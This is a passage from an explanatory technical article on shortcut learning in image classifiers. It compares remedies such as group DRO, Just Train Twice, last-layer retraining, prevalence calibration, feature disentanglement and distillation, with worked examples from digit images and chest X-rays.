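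Another way is to test the detector on data from elsewhere. A drop in performance can reveal an unknown shortcut, though it doesn't identify the cause. Phuntsho and colleagues could confirm independent external validation in only 173 of the 705 medical imaging studies they reviewed (24.5%). They also point out that a separate hospital may use the same scanners, image processing and referral practices as the original one. A shortcut based on any of these would still work there, so the test wouldn't reveal it.

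## What makes a network rely on the discriminative pattern instead?

The remedy depends on why the network relies on the spurious pattern. The training data may contain too few counterexamples, or the network may have memorised them. The network may also encode the discriminative pattern but give it too little weight.

### Giving counterexamples more weight

The most direct remedy is to collect more counterexamples. For the 1,000 digit images, 900 new images with the wrong mark would lower the mark's predictivity to 50%. Counting each of the 50 existing counterexamples 19 times in the loss takes less work. The aligned images and the counterexamples then push the mark's weight equally in opposite directions from the first step, so the network doesn't start by learning the mark. But the data still contain only 50 different counterexamples, which a large network can memorise.

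Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied a stricter form of weighting called group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). It divides the training examples into groups by label and shortcut, such as water birds on land, and minimises the average loss of the worst group,

$$\max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \text{loss}_i,$$

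where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. They tested it on Waterbirds, where the smallest group had 56 of the 4,795 training images, and on hair colour in CelebA. Their third dataset was MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" often go with a contradiction. The table gives worst-group test accuracy:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
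| Ordinary, to convergence | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, to convergence | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Group DRO hardly helped on CelebA and MultiNLI when training ran to convergence. The networks fitted almost every training example, so the loss was near zero in every group and group DRO had nothing left to improve. Stopping early prevented this memorisation and made group DRO work. Without group DRO, early stopping made results worse for the small groups in CelebA, because ordinary training fits the large groups first at their expense. A strong penalty on large weights also made group DRO work on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. Group DRO with early stopping lowered average accuracy by one to four percentage points compared with ordinary training to convergence.

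Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. In one Waterbirds network, the smallest group lost 15.4 points and the largest lost 1.0. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and the developer tunes $C$. In the digit images, this adds $0.2C$ for a group of 25 counterexamples and about $0.05C$ for a group of 475 aligned images.

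Ordinary training with balanced groups can work about as well as group DRO. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* reports a worst-group accuracy of 90.0% on Waterbirds for balanced training, compared with a published 91.4% for group DRO. On three other datasets, balanced training had the higher average score, but the difference was larger than the variation between runs only on coloured digits.

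### Finding counterexamples without labels

These methods require a label for the shortcut on every training example. Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, instead treats a network's errors as likely counterexamples. It trains one network briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the training examples that the first got wrong. If the first network has learned only the corner mark, its errors are exactly the 50 counterexamples.

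JTT relies on the network learning the shortcut first, and on the first stage ending before the network memorises the counterexamples. When a network learns both patterns together, as in the staircase tasks, JTT misses many counterexamples. JTT can also give extra weight to wrong labels. If ten of the aligned digit images were mislabelled, the mark would not match those labels either, and JTT would upweight the ten errors. JTT's published worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 86.0%, lower than that of group DRO, but JTT uses shortcut labels only on the validation set.

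Another approach is to remove some training examples. Mulchandani and Kim showed in 2025 that a few examples with a simple shortcut and a hard discriminative pattern can be enough to make a network rely mainly on the shortcut. In the digit images, these would be smudged digits with a matching mark. A network can classify them only by using the mark or by memorising them, so removing them takes away one reason to learn the mark.

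*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* turns both ideas into a method for selecting data:

1. Train a network and, after each pass through the data, give more weight to the examples with the lowest loss. This strengthens its reliance on the shortcut.
2. Freeze this network and train another, adding the logarithm of the frozen network's probabilities to its outputs. The shortcut's contribution is already in the sum, so the new network mainly has to learn the discriminative pattern.
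3. Average each example's loss over all passes, separately for the two networks. A high average in the biased network suggests a counterexample, and a high average in the other suggests a hard discriminative pattern.
4. Keep the likely counterexamples. Fill the remaining places with other examples, either the easiest ones or, for a small subset, a sample from every level of difficulty.

The averages are a proxy for a memorisation score, which measures how much a network's answer on an example depends on having trained on that example. Computing the score directly would take far too much training.

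Ordinary training on the selected 10% of the data raised worst-group accuracy from 81.2% to 91.9% on Waterbirds and from 56.6% to 83.4% on coloured digits. Worst-group accuracy also rose on two other image datasets, from 73.2% to 79.4% on MetaShift and from 66.0% to 84.3% on UrbanCars-B. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%.

Balancing the groups may account for much of the gain on some datasets. A random 10% sample with equal groups, which requires group labels, reached 92.7% on Waterbirds and 84.0% on UrbanCars-B, but only 71.7% on coloured digits, where results varied widely between runs.

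Gains from different papers are hard to compare because their baselines differ. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments and 81.2% here.

### Evening out the margins

An example's margin is the network's output multiplied by the example's label, so a larger margin means a more confident correct answer. The usual loss keeps falling as margins grow, even after the answer is right, and a network can easily enlarge them by using a shortcut on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label. Puli and colleagues proposed losses that instead favour similar margins on all examples.

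A linear experiment with 300 weights and 1,000 training examples shows why requiring equal margins can help. If every margin must be 1, the output must equal the label on every example, which gives 1,000 equations in 300 unknowns. A weight of 1 on the discriminative pattern and 0 on everything else solves them all, because that pattern always equals the label. With random noise in the other inputs, there is almost certainly no other solution, so equal margins rule out relying on the spurious pattern.

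This argument fails when there are more weights than examples. In the earlier calculation with a threshold of 24 counterexamples, the maximum-margin classifier already has a margin of exactly 1 on every training example, so making the margins equal would change nothing, and the classifier can still rely on the shortcut.

### Large learning rates

The learning rate, which is the step size of gradient descent, can matter as much as a specialised remedy. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks to 100% training accuracy at many different rates. Higher rates generally led to better accuracy when the shortcut no longer predicted the label:

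| Task and network | Lowest test accuracy | Highest test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Coloured digits, ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Dim digit beside a bright one, ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Photograph joined to a digit, ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| CelebA, transformer (worst group) | 40.9% | 48.2% |

One proposed explanation for the effect is that, once a network has learned the shortcut, large steps quickly make its outputs larger. The network becomes confidently wrong on counterexamples, which then dominate the loss.

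In the digit images, the 950 aligned images push the mark's weight up as hard as the 50 counterexamples push it down when the mark contributes 2.94 to the output. If a large update doubled this contribution, the counterexamples would push the weight down about 19 times as hard as the aligned images pushed it up. The total push towards the digit would be no greater than before, so the immediate effect would be to unlearn the shortcut. Barsbey and colleagues likewise describe large updates that repeatedly reset the parts of a network that rely on the shortcut.

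In ResNet-18, test accuracy correlated strongly with the largest share of the loss that came from counterexamples at any point in training. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Other settings also had large effects. In one comparison on coloured digits, tuning batch size, momentum or a penalty on large weights gave best accuracies of 89.7% to 91.2%, while tuning the learning rate gave 92.2%. The gain on CelebA was much smaller than the ResNet gains in the table. Learning rates that are too high make training unstable.

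Puli and colleagues had suggested that large learning rates help by evening out the margins. But on two datasets, Barsbey and colleagues found that the average losses of aligned examples and counterexamples were closer together at low rates, the opposite of what this predicts. This is evidence against that explanation of why large learning rates help, but not against loss functions designed to even out the margins. Barsbey and colleagues also warn that methods such as JTT, which depend on how networks normally learn, may behave differently at another learning rate.

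### Retraining the last layer

If a network already encodes the discriminative pattern, a developer may only have to change how the last layer uses it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson train a network normally, freeze everything except the last layer, and refit that layer on a small held-out set with groups of equal size. The examples should be held out because the network may have memorised the counterexamples in its training set, which would make its internal activity on them misleading.

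In the network whose last hidden layer contains $c$ for the digit and $s$ for the mark, the output is $3s$. On balanced data, $s$ is useless and $c$ gives every label, so retraining changes the output to a multiple of $c$. Retraining could not do this if the earlier layers had never computed $c$. They could fail to compute it in networks like those of Shah and colleagues, which ignored every complex pattern when a simple one was available.

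Many networks encode enough of the discriminative pattern to rely on it. Izmailov and colleagues (2022) found that after last-layer retraining, networks trained in the ordinary way did nearly as well as networks trained with methods designed for group robustness. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) reached a similar conclusion by removing weights from a trained network. The remaining subnetwork grouped images by class instead of by shortcut, and its worst-group accuracy was competitive with that of other methods.

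The amount of balanced data needed depends on how the new layer is fitted. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 numbers. Suppose each is $\pm1$, one always equals the label, and the others are random. A simple rule weights each number by its correlation with the label in $m$ balanced examples. The random numbers have chance correlations of about $1/\sqrt m$ with the label, which give the rule an error rate of about $\Phi(-\sqrt{m/2048})$, where $\Phi$ is again the normal distribution function. The error rate is 31% for 500 examples, 16% for 2,000 and 2.4% for 8,000.

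A rule that picks the single best number would need only about 20 examples. A penalty that favours few nonzero weights can therefore greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Real networks spread patterns over several neurons, so this figure is only a rough guide.

The smallest group also limits the balanced set. With 56 water birds on land, four equal groups would contain only 224 images.

Retraining has a published worst-group accuracy of 92.1% on Waterbirds. In the data selection experiments, it raised the score from 66.0% to 77.5% on UrbanCars-B but only from 73.2% to 75.2% on MetaShift.

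### Treating the shortcut as a calibration problem

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, leave the network unchanged and correct its scores by calibrating them. With calibrated scores, for example, about 60% of patients who score 0.6 have the disease. If pneumothorax is more common among patients with a chest drain, calibrating separately for patients with and without drains gives those with drains higher scores. These higher scores can become a problem when the link between drain and disease changes.

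Let $\pi_g$ be the share of patients in group $g$ who have the disease in the training data, and $\pi^*$ a common reference value. A score $r$ has odds of $r/(1-r)$. Moving it to the reference prevalence multiplies these odds by

$$\frac{\pi^*/(1-\pi^*)}{\pi_g/(1-\pi_g)}.$$

Suppose 75% of patients with a drain have a pneumothorax, compared with 25% of those without a drain, and $\pi^* = 0.5$. The correction divides the odds by three for patients with a drain and multiplies them by three for the others. Before the correction, a patient with a pneumothorax but no drain might score 0.4, and a healthy patient with a drain 0.6. After it, their scores are 0.67 and 0.33, so the patient with the pneumothorax now ranks higher.

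Kina and Petersen fit a separate correction curve for each group on validation data. They measured AUROC separately for aligned patients and for counterexamples, who had either a pneumothorax without a drain or a drain without a pneumothorax. For a DenseNet, a convolutional network, the correction raised AUROC from 0.23 to 0.73 on counterexamples and lowered it from 0.995 to 0.73 on aligned patients.

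These values show that the DenseNet had learned something about the disease. If its scores depended only on the drain and chance, the two AUROCs would add up to 1, so a correction that made them equal would leave both at 0.5. Last-layer retraining did worse, with 0.81 on aligned patients and 0.45 on counterexamples. It may have had too little data, since a balanced subset of the validation set could contain at most about 290 images if both classes were equally common.

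The correction can also go too far. With MedSigLIP, a pretrained medical image model, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.76 on aligned patients and rose from 0.57 to 0.87 on counterexamples. All of these results come from a test set of only 100 images.

The method requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. Kina and Petersen also propose a training penalty that does not require this. Within each class, the penalty reduces the difference between the average scores of patients with and without a drain. With another pretrained model, MedImageInsight, the penalty gave an AUROC of 0.77 on aligned patients and 0.89 on counterexamples.

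### Separating the patterns inside the network

Feature disentanglement tries to keep information about the shortcut out of the part of the network that makes the diagnosis. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares several versions. Most of its networks reduce each image to four numbers, two for predicting the disease and two for the shortcut, and a penalty discourages statistical dependence between the two pairs. The adversarial version has no separate pairs. It trains the network to make the shortcut hard to predict.

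The shortcut was line thickness for handwritten digits, sex for fluid around the lungs, and an artificial filter for deposits in the retina. It agreed with the label in 95% of training images. The table gives AUROC on test images in which this link was reversed:

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing the groups | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
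| Adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation penalty | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation penalty and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information penalty | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Müller and Berens recommend combining rebalancing with a distance correlation penalty, but on the digits and X-rays the combination improved on rebalancing alone by at most 0.01. The penalty helped most clearly on the retinal scans, where the results of rebalancing alone varied considerably between runs. The mutual information penalty did about as well as the combination, but training with it on the X-rays took 52 minutes, compared with three for the combination and two for rebalancing alone.

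The penalty had a larger effect on the encoding of sex. After rebalancing, a simple classifier could still tell a patient's sex from the two disease numbers in 67% of X-rays. Adding the penalty lowered this to 54%, close to guessing, while barely changing the AUROC for the disease.

The remedies helped less when the shortcut was weaker. On digits, they brought no substantial gain until the agreement exceeded 85%, but on X-rays, several helped at 70% to 85%.

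### Learning from a teacher trained on clean data

In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) train a teacher network on a small set of images without the shortcut, then a student network on the remaining images, which contain the shortcut. Small classifiers attached to the intermediate layers of both networks predict the disease, and the student's loss includes the difference between its predictions and the teacher's at each depth.

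In their main experiments, the teacher had 20% of the data. The table shows results for pneumothorax when the shortcut was a small square in a fixed position. Each value is the gap between the share of sick patients detected when the square pointed to the right label and when it pointed to the wrong one:

| Method | Square agrees with 95% of labels | Square agrees with 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.91 | 0.39 |
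| Group DRO | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| JTT | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Distillation | 0.09 | 0.13 |

An ordinary network trained on data without the shortcut had a gap of 0.02. Distillation was less effective against faint noise over the whole X-ray, and the gap there was still 0.37 at 95% agreement.

The comparison probably favours distillation, because Boland and colleagues did not tune group DRO or JTT for these datasets, and group DRO depends heavily on regularization. The student also learns, through its teacher, from clean images in which only the disease predicts the label.

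Guiding the intermediate layers was important. When the square agreed with every label, the gap was 0.08 with guidance at five intermediate layers and 0.66 with guidance only at the output. On skin images, a teacher trained on just 56 clean images reduced the bias substantially. But the teacher's training images have to be almost entirely clean. The student did noticeably worse even when the fixed square appeared in only 5% of the teacher's positive images and in none of its negative ones.

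### Several shortcuts at once

Removing one shortcut can strengthen another. Zhiheng Li and colleagues called this a "Whac-A-Mole dilemma" in the title of a 2023 paper. Suppose every digit image also has a thick or thin border that matches the corner mark, so both agree with 950 of the 1,000 labels. A developer who knows only about the mark adds 900 images in which the mark is wrong but the border matches the label. The mark's predictivity falls from 95% to 50%, while the border's rises from 95% to 97.4%.

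Müller and Berens cite DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 detectors as a real case in which networks may have had several redundant shortcuts. Balancing the data on one recorded attribute does not protect against the other shortcuts, so a developer should test again for them after each remedy.

Methods that don't target a named shortcut may do better. Boland and colleagues added two shortcuts to the training images, one for each class. Distillation outperformed JTT and group DRO at every shortcut strength they tested, and in most cases came close to a network trained without shortcuts. It still required a teacher trained on images free of both shortcuts.

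### What the developer has to know

Most remedies require someone to have identified the shortcut:

| Remedy | Required information about the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Group DRO, rebalancing, disentanglement | A label for every training example |
| JTT | Labels on the validation set, for tuning |
| Last-layer retraining | Labels on a small held-out set |
| Recalibration | Labels on the validation set and for every new input |
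| Distillation | A small set of images without the shortcut |
| Memorisation-guided selection, *Out of Spuriousity* | No labels |
| Large learning rate | No labels for training |

Labelling a few hundred held-out examples is often feasible, so last-layer retraining is a practical choice once someone knows about the shortcut. Memorisation-guided selection doesn't use these labels, but it assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the discriminative pattern. If the discriminative pattern is easier, the examples with high early losses may be unusual or mislabelled, and giving them more influence could do harm. The developer still needs some counterexamples to check whether the method worked.

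### When using a shortcut is reasonable

A pattern that doesn't define the class can still be useful if its link to the label is stable, as in Bell and Wang's example of tides and the brightness of the night.

The network described earlier classifies every legible digit correctly and uses the corner mark only for the 10% that are illegible. If the mark agrees with a share $p$ of the labels when the network is in use, its accuracy is $90\% + 10\%\times p$. Guessing on the illegible digits would give 95%, so using the mark is better on average whenever $p$ exceeds 50%. It gains 4.5 points if the agreement stays at 95% and loses 4.5 if it falls to 5%. Even when using the mark improves the average, accuracy on counterexamples is only 90%, compared with 95% for guessing.

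Using a shortcut is reasonable when its link to the label is likely to last and errors on counterexamples are no more serious than other errors. Using a chest drain as a shortcut fails the second condition because the counterexamples include untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.
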